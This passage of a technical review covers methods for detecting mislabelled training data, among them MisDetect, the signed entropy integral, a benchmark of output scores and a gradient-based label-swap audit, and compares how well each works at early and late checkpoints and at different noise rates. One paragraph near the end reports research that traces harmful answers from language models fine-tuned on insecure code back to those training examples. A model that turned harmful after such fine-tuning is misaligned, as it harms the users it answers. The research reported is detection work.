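where N is the size of the clean pool and H is the Hessian of the loss. This is the length of the example's gradient after a correction for curvature. The step is meant to spare correct labels that have a high loss, but such examples can also have long gradients. On a census dataset, it raised the F1 score by about 3% compared with using the early loss alone. The second classifier added a further 7.6%, so most of the improvement on this dataset came from information about neighbours instead of gradients.

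Deng, Chai and colleagues tested MisDetect on 15 image and tabular datasets, 12 of them with artificially flipped labels. On CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong, MisDetect had an F1 score of 0.86, compared with 0.79 for Co-teaching, 0.74 for Cleanlab and 0.62 for a single round of early-loss detection. On CIFAR-100 the scores were 0.79, 0.61, 0.48 and 0.51, in the same order. MisDetect's lead over Cleanlab averaged 14% across the datasets.

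The test setup somewhat favoured MisDetect. The number of examples to remove per round is set by taking the midpoint of a rough range for the noise rate, such as 10% to 30%, and dividing it by five, the typical number of rounds. For the two CIFAR datasets, this meant removing 4% of the examples in each round, or 20% after five rounds, which is exactly the true noise rate. A user with the same rough range but 12% wrong labels would also have removed 20% of the examples, which is too many.

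The baselines also didn't include AUM. In Pickler and colleagues' benchmark, at the same noise rate and with similar random flips, AUM found 93% of the wrong labels on CIFAR-10 and 91% on CIFAR-100. The benchmark supplied the exact number of wrong labels and flagged that many examples, so AUM's F1 scores were also 0.93 and 0.91. The comparison is rough because AUM had this information and the networks differed, but it gives little reason to prefer MisDetect's more complicated procedure for random errors in images.

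### The signed entropy integral

Entropy can also describe a single prediction, where it measures how evenly the network spreads its probability over the classes. In *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that this entropy fell steadily during training for correctly labelled medical images but stayed high for mislabelled ones and for some difficult images with correct labels. They therefore gave it a sign, positive if the predicted class matches the recorded label and negative if it doesn't. The signed entropy integral (SEI) adds up these values over all epochs, and a low total suggests a wrong label.

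When a network's prediction contradicts the label, the formula gives the epoch more weight if the prediction is hesitant than if it is confident, whereas the loss and the margin do the reverse. Suppose a network with three classes gives probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and the label is the second class. The entropy is 0.11, so that epoch adds −0.11. Probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 also contradict the label, but add −1.09, about ten times as much. This is harmless only if networks rarely become confident about the true class of mislabelled images.

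Li, Zheng and colleagues tested SEI on photographs of skin lesions (ISIC), photographs of retinas (DeepDRiD) and microscope images of prostate tissue (PANDA). They trained CLIP, a network that matches images with text descriptions, for 150 epochs. The table shows F1 scores, in percent, when 20% of the labels were wrong. The wrong labels went more often to classes that another network had confused.

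| Dataset | AUM | Entropy without the sign, all epochs | Signed entropy, last epoch | SEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC | 57.2 | 45.1 | 44.6 | 59.4 |
| DeepDRiD | 48.2 | 47.9 | 44.3 | 52.7 |
| PANDA | 68.3 | 61.5 | 56.3 | 78.2 |

SEI had the highest F1 score on all three datasets at every noise rate from 10% to 50%, including with symmetric noise. It also scored highest on two datasets with real labelling errors. On chest X-rays from CheXpert, where the majority vote of five radiologists was taken as the true label, SEI scored 83.6% and AUM 80.3%. On CIFAR-100N, which has human labels for CIFAR-100, SEI scored 81.4% and AUM 74.5%.

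CLIP explains only a small part of these results, since SEI's scores were 1 to 3 points lower with an ordinary 50-layer network at the same 20% noise rate. The two middle columns show that the sign and the sum over epochs both mattered a great deal. But Li, Zheng and colleagues did not test a simple count of the epochs in which the prediction contradicts the label, which also uses both, so it is unclear how much the entropy adds.

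The thresholds complicate the comparison with AUM too. SEI uses the extra-class method and flags every example that scores below the extra class's average. With four classes, as in PANDA, this means giving a fifth of the training images a false label, and judging those images requires another run. F1 scores depend on the threshold as well as the ranking, so some of SEI's lead may come from a better threshold. Even the methods with the best scores leave many errors for a person to correct. On DeepDRiD, SEI has an F1 score of 52.7%, while flagging every image would give 33.3%.

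SEI adds little computing time or storage. It increased the time per epoch on PANDA from 127.6 to 135.9 seconds and needed only one running total per image.

### The benchmark by Pickler and colleagues

To compare output scores on equal terms, Pickler and colleagues divide each detection method into three parts:

- The gathering strategy is in-sample if the network trains on the examples that it scores. It is out-of-sample if separate networks each score examples left out of their own training, as in Cleanlab.
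- The disagreement measure compares an output with the label. The main options are the loss, the logit margin and whether the predicted class differs from the label.
- The aggregation method turns the values from different epochs into one score, for example by averaging them or using only the last epoch.

In these terms, AUM is in-sample, uses the margin and averages over epochs. The scheme also revealed combinations that nobody had tried, and eight of them became new entries in the benchmark. One of these averages the predicted probabilities over all epochs before computing a margin:

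score = log(highest mean probability of any other class) − log(mean probability of the recorded label)

Pickler and colleagues recommend this combination as the default. They tested the methods in 17 settings: six versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with artificial noise, four image datasets with human or web labels, and seven tabular datasets with symmetric noise. They tuned each network on held-out data with noisy labels, as a user without correct labels would have to, and chose the number of epochs that gave the highest accuracy on those data.

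The table gives the percentage of wrong labels missed in all but two of the image settings. In those two, where half the labels were flipped symmetrically, the best scores missed 5.6% on CIFAR-10 and 8.1% on CIFAR-100.

| Dataset and noise | Loss, last epoch | Margin, last epoch | Mean margin (AUM) | Mean confidence | Margin of mean probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 9.0 | 9.4 | 7.1 | 7.6 | 7.2 |
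| CIFAR-10, 20% pair-flip | 13.3 | 11.7 | 8.3 | 8.1 | 6.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% symmetric | 12.6 | 15.8 | 9.0 | 9.8 | 9.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% pair-flip | 49.3 | 29.6 | 22.2 | 41.4 | 17.7 |
| CIFAR-10N, majority vote (9%) | 33.9 | 33.4 | 23.9 | 25.2 | 23.4 |
| CIFAR-10N, "worst" (40%) | 15.8 | 15.0 | 13.1 | 15.4 | 12.6 |
| Clothing1M, web labels (38%) | 32.3 | 30.5 | 29.1 | 31.6 | 28.4 |
| Food-101N, web labels (19%) | 43.8 | 46.2 | 37.7 | 33.1 | 35.1 |

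The margin of the mean probabilities was within two percentage points of the best method in all ten image settings. The choice between loss and margin mattered most for pair-flip noise on CIFAR-100, where the last epoch's loss missed nearly half the wrong labels and the margin missed 30%. We would expect this from the truck example. On Food-101N, however, confidence did better than the margin, and Pickler and colleagues have no explanation for this.

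All seven tabular datasets had 20% symmetric noise, but the results varied enormously:

| Dataset | Loss, last epoch | Mean margin (AUM) | Margin of mean probabilities | Margin from averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiotocography | 45.4 | 31.1 | 30.6 | 28.9 |
| Credit Fraud | 13.6 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Human Activity | 33.9 | 7.7 | 8.3 | 5.5 |
| Letter Recognition | 9.1 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
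| Mushroom | 2.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Satellite | 10.5 | 10.7 | 10.7 | 11.6 |
| Sensorless Drive | 0.6–0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The recommended method missed 0.2% of the wrong labels on Mushroom and 30.6% on Cardiotocography. Much of this difference is probably due to the difficulty of the classification task, since the networks reached 99% accuracy on correctly labelled test data for Mushroom but only 79% for Cardiotocography. The detection rate on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another, even when the amount and type of noise are the same.

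### Human and web labels

Detection worked less well on human and web labels than on randomly flipped ones. On CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric noise, the best score missed about 7% of the wrong labels. It missed about 23% on the majority-vote labels of CIFAR-10N, 28% on Clothing1M and 33% on Food-101N.

These figures come from different noise rates, which directly affect them. Each method flags as many examples as there are wrong labels, so it flags one correct label for every wrong one it misses. For a noise rate d, the false positive rate is the share of wrong labels missed times d / (1 − d). The next table applies this formula to the best score in each setting.

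| Dataset | Noise rate | Wrong labels missed | Correct labels flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric | 20% | 7.1% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10N, majority vote | 9.0% | 23.4% | 2.3% |
| CIFAR-10N, "worst" | 40.2% | 12.6% | 8.5% |
| Food-101N | 18.5% | 33.1% | 7.5% |
| Clothing1M | 38.3% | 28.4% | 17.6% |

The share of wrong labels missed is much higher for the majority-vote labels of CIFAR-10N than for symmetric noise, but the false positive rates are similar. Part of the gap arises because fewer flags are available when errors are rarer. Only 9% of the majority-vote labels are wrong, so a small number of correct labels that look suspicious takes up a large part of the available flags.

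Two comparisons with more similar noise rates suggest that real errors are also harder to detect for reasons other than the noise rate. On CIFAR-10, the best score missed 5.6% of the errors when half the labels were flipped at random, and 12.6% of the errors in the "worst" human labels. Both tests used the same images and the same type of network. Food-101N, with 101 classes and a noise rate of 18.5%, is similar in both respects to CIFAR-100 with 20% symmetric noise, but the best score missed 33% of the errors on Food-101N and 9% on CIFAR-100. This second comparison is weaker because the images and networks differ.

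In one class of Clothing1M, 1,185 labels were wrong and 149 were correct, and most methods did no better than random guessing on that class. Early learning depends on most labels being correct, so changing the output score is unlikely to solve this problem.

### Averaging predictions and averaging weights

Averaging over epochs usually worked better than using the last epoch alone, even though Pickler and colleagues had already chosen a good point to stop training. On the majority-vote labels, averaging the margin reduced the share of wrong labels missed from 33.4% to 23.9%. The improvement was largest where the network had memorised many wrong labels by the end of training. On Human Activity, averaging the loss over all epochs reduced the share missed from 33.9% to 5.5%. On Satellite, where the last epoch already worked well, averaging made almost no difference.

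The benchmark also includes a score that uses the parameter trajectory directly. Stochastic weight averaging takes the mean of the parameters saved at each epoch, and the resulting network makes a single prediction for every example. On CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric noise, its margin missed 12.1% of the wrong labels, compared with 9.4% for the last epoch alone. Pickler and colleagues think that the nearly untrained parameters from the first epochs make the average worse. Starting the average later might help, but they did not test this. Averaged weights worked much better on tabular data, where small networks trained for hundreds of epochs, so the nearly untrained epochs were a smaller share of the run.

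Several more complicated ways of using the recorded losses and predictions did worse than averaging. One score counts the epochs before the network first predicts the recorded label. On CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric noise, this score missed 19.2%, while counting all the epochs in which the prediction disagreed with the label missed 7.6%. A network can briefly predict a wrong recorded label by chance, and the first score ignores any disagreements after that.

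CTRL, which groups examples with similar loss curves, was inconsistent. For pair-flip noise, one version had the best result on CIFAR-10, missing 5.3%, but missed 29.5% on CIFAR-100. On Cardiotocography, another version missed 20.9%, far less than any of the averages did. The shape of the curve can therefore contain useful information that an average loses, although CTRL doesn't extract it reliably. The benchmark did not include the LSTM.

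Out-of-sample scoring uses a network that was not trained on the example being scored, so the network cannot have memorised that example's label, but this seldom improved detection. For pair-flip noise on CIFAR-10, the mean margin missed 18.7% of mislabelled examples out-of-sample and 8.3% in-sample. Out-of-sample scoring also trains each network on fewer examples, and scores from different networks may not be comparable. It improved last-epoch scores on some datasets where the networks had memorised wrong labels, but averaging in-sample scores over epochs still worked better in those cases and needed only one training run.

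### Gradients and outputs in the same test

Pickler and colleagues did not test gradient scores, but George and colleagues compared them with scores based on losses and predictions, using the same data and models. Their detectors included AUM, the loss, TracIn, AGRA's comparison of gradient directions, and self-influence computed from a fully trained model. The main experiments used 19 text and tabular datasets labelled by imperfect rules, and a second set used artificial noise. The models were linear classifiers on transformed features and ensembles of decision trees.

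One test retrained the classifier after correcting the labels of the 10% of examples that each detector ranked most suspicious. For most detectors, this produced a better classifier than correcting random examples. AGRA's results were the most consistent, but the detectors' results overlapped heavily and the best detector varied between datasets, so the test does not show a general advantage for gradients.

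George and colleagues found only a mild correlation between how well a detector ranked wrong labels and how good the retrained classifier was. A detector can help by correcting the labels that most affect the classifier, even if it finds fewer wrong labels overall. AGRA's lead is therefore compatible with its poor detection on the YouTube comments.

A detector's performance on artificial noise did not clearly predict its performance on errors from the labelling rules, which is consistent with the differences between random and real errors in the image benchmark. When the researchers chose the settings using validation data with noisy labels, the best threshold was usually the one that removed nothing. Removing flagged examples generally helped only when the validation labels were correct.

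Linear models also give gradients less opportunity to add information, because their output gradients stay fixed during training. TracIn's self-influence is then the sum over checkpoints of

η × ‖p − y‖² × ‖x‖²

Apart from the learning rate η and the fixed length of the feature list x, this score contains only output errors. AGRA can still use the similarity between different inputs. In a deep network, the output gradients also change as the network learns, which a linear model cannot reproduce.

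Neither benchmark compared gradients and outputs from the same early checkpoint of a deep network. Pickler and colleagues followed neural networks from epoch to epoch but recorded only outputs. George and colleagues computed gradients mainly for simpler models and combined the training-based scores over whole runs. The two benchmarks therefore don't show whether an early gradient would reveal wrong labels that the margin misses. The closest evidence comes from Hergert and Jelasity, whose gradient-based and prediction-based detectors were both competitive with earlier methods. A more decisive test would compute EL2N, the margin and the direction of the gradient at the same checkpoints, flag the same number of examples with each, and count the wrong labels that only the gradient direction finds.

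## What changes when the same run is read early and late

A score that works at epoch 2 may fail at epoch 40, so any comparison between gradient-based and output-based scores depends on the checkpoint. Li and colleagues compared both kinds of score at an early and a late checkpoint of the same runs. They fine-tuned two networks pretrained on ImageNet, a small vision transformer (ViT-S) and a small convolutional network (ConvNeXt-T), and saved five checkpoints between epochs 2 and 40. When about 40% of the human labels were wrong, the final networks predicted 99% to 100% of those wrong labels. The results below are averages over five runs, mostly for a fixed sample of 5,000 training images.

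The study's new detector, the label-swap audit, is designed for the last of these checkpoints. It is meant for someone who has a finished model and its training set, but no earlier checkpoints and no labels known to be correct.

### The label-swap audit

The audit needs the gradient of each example twice, once with the recorded label and once with an alternative:

1. Compute the gradient of the example's loss in a few late layers, which for ViT-S contain about 3 million parameters.
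2. Replace every entry by its absolute value and divide by the sum of all entries. The result, the gradient allocation, shows where the example would change the network but not how strongly.
3. Average the allocations of all examples with the same recorded label.
4. Compute the example's margin, which is its cosine similarity with the average for its own label minus its highest similarity with the average for any other label.
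5. Relabel the example as that closest other class, then recompute its allocation and margin.
6. Flag the example if the new label gives the higher margin.

An invented example with four parameters shows the effect of relabelling. Suppose a network has several classes, with an average allocation of (0.72, 0.18, 0.08, 0.02) for "cat" and (0.02, 0.08, 0.18, 0.72) for "dog", and no other class has a similar average. The table tracks a picture of a cat whose recorded label is "dog".

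| Label used | Allocation | Similarity to "cat" | Similarity to "dog" | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog (recorded) | (0.18, 0.72, 0.02, 0.08) | 0.47 | 0.22 | −0.25 |
| Cat (alternative) | (0.72, 0.18, 0.08, 0.02) | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

With its recorded label, the picture resembles neither class well. Its inputs to each layer are those of a cat, but the errors passed back through the network are those of an example labelled "dog". Relabelling it "cat" makes the two agree, so the audit flags the picture and proposes that correction. Relabelling a correctly labelled cat would lower its score from 0.90 to −0.25, so the audit would leave it alone. The rule needs no threshold because it compares two scores for the same example. Auditing 5,000 images took 14 to 27 seconds, about a hundredth of the training time.

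### Why the signal outlasts memorisation

Fitting a wrong label makes its gradient short, which is why the loss and the gradient's length stop revealing it. Li and colleagues show that this shrinkage is a single common factor. If p_y is the probability of the label y, the gradient is

∇ℓ(x, y) = −(1 − p_y) × (∇h_y(x) − the sum of r_c × ∇h_c(x) over all other classes c)

where r_c = p_c / (1 − p_y) is the share of the remaining probability that goes to class c. As the network fits the label, 1 − p_y approaches zero and shortens every entry of the gradient by the same proportion. Dividing by the sum of the entries cancels it.

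Suppose a three-class network gives the recorded label a probability of 0.1 and the other two classes 0.6 and 0.3. The output errors are −0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. After memorisation, the probabilities might be 0.99, 0.0067 and 0.0033, which makes the errors −0.01, 0.0067 and 0.0033. The errors are now 90 times smaller, and the loss has dropped from 2.30 to 0.01. Dividing each absolute error by their sum gives 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17 both before and after memorisation.

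Dividing each gradient by its length matters only for the class averages, because cosine similarity already ignores the length of an individual gradient. Without the division, a few examples with long gradients dominate each average, and many of those examples are likely to be mislabelled. On the "worst" human labels of CIFAR-10N, leaving out the division lowered the final AUC for ViT-S from 0.965 to 0.784. Keeping the signs of the gradient entries instead of taking absolute values lowered it to 0.765.

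The proof covers only the common factor. The shares r_c and the output gradients can still change during training, and in the last layers they change a lot. Averaged over eleven noisy image settings, an audit that used only ViT-S's classification layer had an AUC of 0.957 after epoch 2 and 0.654 after epoch 40. The standard audit, which uses the last four blocks but not the classification layer, still had an AUC of 0.958 at the end. The common shortcut of computing gradients only for the last layer therefore loses little of the signal early in training but most of it later. Li and colleagues say this happens because memorisation changes the final features more than it changes the activations of earlier blocks.

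### Epoch 2 against epoch 40

The next table gives the AUC early and late in the run for the two sets of human labels with about 40% errors. TracIn here sums self-influence over all five checkpoints.

| Network and labels | Loss, epoch 2 | Audit, epoch 2 | Loss, epoch 40 | Audit, epoch 40 | TracIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, CIFAR-10N "worst" | 0.980 | 0.992 | 0.757 | 0.965 | 0.934 |
| ViT-S, CIFAR-100N | 0.932 | 0.944 | 0.799 | 0.912 | 0.920 |
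| ConvNeXt-T, CIFAR-10N "worst" | 0.981 | 0.989 | 0.741 | 0.954 | 0.948 |
| ConvNeXt-T, CIFAR-100N | 0.917 | 0.910 | 0.777 | 0.874 | 0.918 |

In the first row, ranking examples by their loss at epoch 2 places a random mislabelled example below a random correctly labelled one in 2% of cases. At epoch 40 this error is 24%, while the audit's error rises only from 0.8% to 3.5%. Gradient length is no better than the loss at the late checkpoint, with an AUC of 0.748.

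Early in training, gradients improve little on a forward pass alone. The audit beats the loss by about 0.01 in three of the four rows and is slightly worse in the fourth. Li and colleagues also computed the margin from step 4 on the network's final features, which requires no gradients. While the network had fitted few wrong labels, this margin separated wrong from correct labels slightly better than the one computed from allocations. These figures don't show whether the scores find different wrong labels.

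TracIn uses the whole history, but it does worse than the epoch-2 loss alone in three rows and differs from it by only 0.001 in the fourth. Someone who has saved a good early checkpoint may therefore gain nothing by adding later ones.

For ViT-S on the "worst" labels after epoch 40, flagging examples whose predictions contradicted their labels found only 1% of the errors. Flagging every example with a negative feature margin found 7%. The audit found 72%, and 97% of the examples it flagged were mislabelled. The audit's advantage at this stage is even larger for asymmetric noise. When 40% of the labels in every CIFAR-100 class were changed to a similar class, the audit's final AUC was 0.935, compared with 0.590 for the loss and 0.709 for TracIn.

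### False alarms at the early checkpoint

Auditing an early checkpoint finds more wrong labels, but it can also flag many correct ones. The table shows the percentage of training images that the audit flagged with ViT-S.

| Training labels | Labels that are wrong | Flagged, epoch 2 | Flagged, epoch 10 | Flagged, epoch 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, official | 0 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10N "worst" | 39.4 | 38.8 | 32.8 | 28.9 |
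| CIFAR-100, official | 0 | 9.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100N | 41.3 | 40.3 | 25.7 | 19.2 |
| Food-101, symmetric noise | 39.8 | 53.5 | 40.5 | 38.1 |
| Food-101N, web labels | 19.2 | 36.1 | 16.2 | 13.1 |

On CIFAR-100 with its official labels, the audit flagged 9.0% of the images after epoch 2 and 1.0% after epoch 40. A few of these flags may mark real errors in the official labels, but about two-thirds of the early ones were on images from classes the network had not yet learned to recognise reliably. The audit flagged 65% of the images the network still misclassified after epoch 2, compared with 3.6% of the others. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, each with ten times as many training images, so the same number of epochs left far fewer images unlearned.

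False alarms are worse on Food-101N, which has 101 classes of dishes and real web labels. After epoch 2, the network's predictions matched only about 65% of the recorded labels, although 81% of those labels were correct. The audit's precision was about 0.45. In a sample of 5,000 images with 960 wrong labels, the audit flags about 1,800 images, including roughly 800 with wrong labels (about 84% of them) and 1,000 with correct labels (a quarter of them). By epoch 40, precision had risen to 0.74. The audit then flags about 655 images in the same sample, finding half of the wrong labels and wrongly flagging 4% of the correct ones.

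Which checkpoint is better on such a dataset depends on what happens to the flagged examples. If a person checks them by hand, the early checkpoint finds about 300 more errors in that sample but also raises more than 800 extra false alarms. If a program deletes them automatically, the late checkpoint is much safer.

The share of recorded labels that the network predicts is a rough guide to its stage of training. A value well below the share of those labels that are correct suggests that the network has not finished learning the classes, and a value near 100% means that it has memorised the errors. Without an estimate of the noise rate, a user can confidently recognise only the memorisation.

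### When a later checkpoint separates better

The audit's ranking itself improved with training for one kind of noise. Li and colleagues trained ViT-S on 1,000 plant and animal species with 50 images each. One version of the dataset changed 40% of the labels to a random species, and the other, with asymmetric noise, changed 40% to one fixed species in the same broad group. The second column of the table below gives the share of wrong labels that the network already predicted at each checkpoint under asymmetric noise.

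| Epoch | Wrong labels predicted | AUC, asymmetric | Precision, asymmetric | Recall, asymmetric | AUC, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.6% | 0.756 | 0.564 | 0.781 | 0.984 |
| 5 | 59.6% | 0.835 | 0.680 | 0.745 | 0.989 |
| 10 | 95.1% | 0.854 | 0.786 | 0.610 | 0.990 |
| 20 | 99.6% | 0.839 | 0.802 | 0.518 | 0.991 |
| 40 | 100.0% | 0.852 | 0.837 | 0.488 | 0.991 |

After only two epochs, the network's predictions matched nearly a quarter of the wrong labels under asymmetric noise, but only 0.2% when the wrong labels were random species. This is probably because the network could not yet tell related species apart and the consistent mislabelling made this harder. Each species has 30 images with the correct label and 20 labelled as its partner species, so the correct labels have only a small majority. Memorisation is unlikely to explain such a large difference so early.

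The AUC rose by about 0.1 between epochs 2 and 10 and then stayed roughly level, while the audit flagged fewer images and found fewer errors. No other score is available for the intermediate checkpoints, so it is unclear whether the loss would also have improved at first. For classes that are hard to distinguish, epoch 2 can be too early for both the ranking and the flags.

### Other scores at epochs 3 and 10

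Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues (2025), in *LiLAW*, compared several established scores on CIFAR-100 with 50% symmetric noise. LiLAW is a training method that gives each example's loss a weight, calculated from the network's predictions and three learned numbers. One part of the weight measures agreement with the label:

agreement weight = sigmoid(α × p_y − p_max)

Here p_max is the highest probability the network gives any class, and α is one of the learned parameters, which starts at 10. If the network gives the recorded label a probability of 0.8 and no class gets more, the weight is 0.999. If the label gets 0.01 and another class gets 0.8, the weight is 0.33, and a low weight like this suggests that the label is wrong.

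| Score | AUC, epoch 3 | AUC, epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|
| LiLAW agreement weight | 0.984 | 0.978 |
| AUM (mean logit margin) | 0.968 | 0.964 |
| EL2N (length of the output error) | 0.918 | 0.757 |
| GraNd (gradient length) | 0.640 | 0.703 |
| Dataset Cartography | 0.500 | 0.699 |
| Forgetting | 0.500 | 0.578 |

EL2N changes as theory predicts, because the network's errors on wrong labels shrink as it memorises them. AUM hardly changes, probably because its ten-epoch average still includes the first three epochs. Forgetting counts how often the network classifies an example correctly and later gets it wrong, so it cannot tell many examples apart after only three epochs.

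GraNd's result is harder to explain, because its AUC should have fallen for the same reason but rose instead. At epoch 3 it was also far below EL2N's, although the two scores should rank examples similarly when output gradients have similar lengths. If those lengths varied widely between images, they could have hidden the difference in the errors. But in the runs by Li and colleagues, gradient length and the loss had nearly the same AUC after 40 epochs, so GraNd's poor early result may be specific to this set-up.

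The comparison between LiLAW's score and the others also needs caution. EL2N and the agreement weight both use only the predicted probabilities, so in the same network at the same epoch they should rank most examples alike. Yet their AUCs at epoch 10 differ by 0.22. Perhaps EL2N came from ordinary training and the agreement weight from a run in which LiLAW had slowed memorisation. Dataset Cartography's value of exactly 0.500 is surprising too, since average confidence draws on much the same information as AUM.

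Moturu and colleagues don't say alongside these results which network they used. In their main CIFAR-100 experiments, they took a vision transformer already trained on ImageNet and trained only its last two layers for 10 epochs. Such a network can probably memorise less than one trained in full, so epoch 10 may not be very late in this sense.

### Pretrained networks and networks trained from scratch

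Two epochs of fine-tuning take a network further than two epochs of training from random parameters. A pretrained network already responds to shapes and textures, and fine-tuning mostly has to connect these to the new classes. After two epochs of fine-tuning on the official CIFAR-10 labels, ViT-S's predictions differed from only 1.1% of them. A network trained from scratch would still be learning basic features at that point, and its errors would include many correctly labelled images.

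Pretrained networks can also memorise quickly. On the 1,000 species with symmetric noise, ViT-S predicted 5.2% of the wrong labels after epoch 5 and 98.6% after epoch 10, so the useful period ended within those five epochs. In *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels*, Sun, Mo and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs, with the large learning rate typical of training from scratch. After the final epoch, the networks predicted the wrong label for only 7% to 11% of the mislabelled images examined, and still predicted the true class for 71% to 79%. The two experiments differ in dataset, network type and training settings as well as pretraining, but they show that epoch 50 of one run can be an earlier stage of memorisation than epoch 10 of another.

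Even for the same pretrained network, the same epoch number can correspond to different amounts of training. Li and colleagues also trained ViT-S on 10,000 images in the ten CIFAR-10 classes, with 5.2% of the audited labels wrong. Two epochs on this set take about 160 steps, compared with about 780 on the full 50,000 images. The learning rate started low and rose over the first tenth of training, so by epoch 2 it had reached half its peak in the 40-epoch runs but only a quarter in this 80-epoch run. After two epochs, the network's predictions disagreed with 27% of the labels, about five times the true share of errors. The audit already ranked the examples well, with an AUC of 0.97, so the main difficulty was deciding how many to flag.

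Sun and colleagues studied how a different property, the shape of the network's internal representations, changes during training. They treated each image's activations just before the classification layer as a point in a high-dimensional space. They then connected all points within some distance of each other and gradually increased that distance. As the distance grows, loops of connected points appear and later fill in. For example, the corners of a square with sides of length 1 form a loop at a distance of 1, which fills in when the diagonals connect at 1.41. The loop's persistence is the difference, 0.41, and the total persistence is the sum over all loops.

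They compared 300 correctly labelled with 300 mislabelled training images in each of eight runs, at noise rates of about 22% and 45%. At epoch 10 they found no difference between the groups. At epoch 25, only the number of loops differed, and only at the lower noise rate. By epoch 50, total persistence was 1.29 times as high for the mislabelled images at the lower rate and 1.37 times as high at the higher rate. This difference appeared in all eight runs at both rates and remained after they corrected for the overall size of the activations.

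This pattern is the reverse of the loss and EL2N results above, where the difference was clearest early. At epoch 50 the networks still assigned most mislabelled images to their true classes, so the wrong labels had started to affect the representations before they changed most of the predictions. However, persistence describes a group of points, so it cannot flag a single image, and the comparison relies on already knowing which labels are wrong. The loops may not be important either. When Sun and colleagues compared each group with random points that had the same average and spread within every class, they could no longer detect the difference between the groups.

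Total persistence on test images tracked a run's overall noise rate more closely early in training than late. At epoch 10, ResNet-18 runs with higher noise rates almost always had lower total persistence, with a rank correlation of −0.97. At epoch 50, the correlation was −0.23.

### Text and language models

The audit was much less effective on text. Li and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two language models commonly used for classification, on four tasks with just under 40% of the labels wrong. They also fine-tuned a larger model, Qwen3-1.7B, on one of these tasks, classifying human-labelled news articles. Across these nine settings, the audit's AUC on the finished models averaged 0.723, compared with about 0.95 on images. The other scores that use only the finished model averaged between 0.53 and 0.58. For DeBERTa on news articles, the loss had an AUC of 0.46, slightly worse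 than guessing.

TracIn averaged 0.760 and beat the audit in seven of the nine settings, although the overall difference was not statistically significant. The audit found only about 2% of the wrong news labels with RoBERTa and 14% with Qwen3. On text, the earlier checkpoints therefore seem to contain information that the finished model has mostly lost.

Part of the weakness may come from tasks with two classes, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. In these tasks, the gradient for one label is a negative multiple of the gradient for the other. Taking absolute values and normalising makes the two allocations identical, so relabelling an example cannot change its allocation. The audit can still check which class average the example resembles, but it can no longer detect the mismatch between input and label that revealed the cat labelled "dog". The average AUC was 0.68 in the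 four settings with two classes and 0.76 in the five with more. This difference fits the explanation, but it accounts for only part of the gap to images.

There is less evidence on early checkpoints for text. After one epoch on the three tasks with symmetric noise, the audit flagged 40% to 47% of the examples, while 39% to 40% of all labels were wrong. Once training had finished, it flagged between 1% and 12% in eight of the nine settings. In the ninth, where three of the five runs had not memorised the wrong labels, it flagged 25% on average. The number of early flags was roughly right, which is encouraging, but Li and colleagues report neither an AUC nor a precision for them, so many could have fallen on correct labels.

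Gradient comparisons can also pick out harmful training examples in larger language models, though with mixed success. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) examines models fine-tuned to write insecure code, which can then give harmful answers to unrelated questions. To identify the insecure code, it measures how similar each training example's gradient is to the gradients of those harmful answers. The AUC was 0.865 for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model but only 0.604 for a Qwen model. Both models had finished fine-tuning, so the experiment does not show whether an earlier checkpoint would have helped. It is also only indirect evidence about mislabelled text, because insecure code is not the same as a wrong label.

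## How detection changes with the share of wrong labels

When a larger share of the labels is wrong, any flagged example is more likely to be mislabelled, which raises precision. But the wrong labels also pull the network's early predictions away from the true classes, so the scores are worse at separating wrong labels from correct ones, which lowers the AUC. Many published comparisons don't separate these two effects.

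### Precision at different noise rates

Suppose a detector has a recall of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.05. At a noise rate d, its precision is

precision = 0.9 × d / (0.9 × d + 0.05 × (1 − d))

The table applies this to a training set of 50,000 examples.

| Noise rate | Wrong labels flagged | Correct labels flagged | Precision | Share of all examples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 18,000 | 1,500 | 0.92 | 39.0% |
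| 10% | 4,500 | 2,250 | 0.67 | 13.5% |
| 1% | 450 | 2,475 | 0.15 | 5.9% |

The detector separates the two groups equally well in all three rows, but at 1% noise a person would have to check about 6.5 examples for every error found. Reaching a precision of 0.9 at that noise level, with the same recall, would require a false positive rate of 0.1%. Similarly, when Northcutt and colleagues searched the CIFAR-10 test set, the unconfirmed flags fell on only about 2% of the images but made up 80% of all flags.

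As a share of the dataset, the correctly flagged examples are both the flagged share times precision and the noise rate times recall. This gives the relation behind the last column:

flagged share = noise rate × recall / precision

The flagged share equals the noise rate only when precision and recall are equal, which for this detector happens at a noise rate of one third. At higher noise rates, the flagged share is slightly below the noise rate. At 1% noise, it is almost six times the noise rate.

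### Counts and flags from a real detector

A real detector's recall and false positive rate also change with the noise rate. Li and colleagues ran their label-swap audit, which flags an example if another label fits its gradient better, on ViT-S at several noise rates. The final checkpoint is epoch 80 for the first row of the table and epoch 40 for the others.

| Training labels | Labels that are wrong | Flagged, epoch 2 | Flagged, final | Precision, final | Recall, final |
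|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, one random annotator | 5.2% | 9–10% | 1.4% | 89% | 24% |
| CIFAR-10N, majority vote | 8.3% | 9.2% | 4.5% | 93% | 51% |
| CIFAR-10N, single worker | 16.5% | 17.4% | 11.8% | 96% | 69% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric | 20.3% | 21.8% | 19.4% | 98% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10N, "worst" | 39.4% | 38.8% | 28.9% | 97% | 72% |
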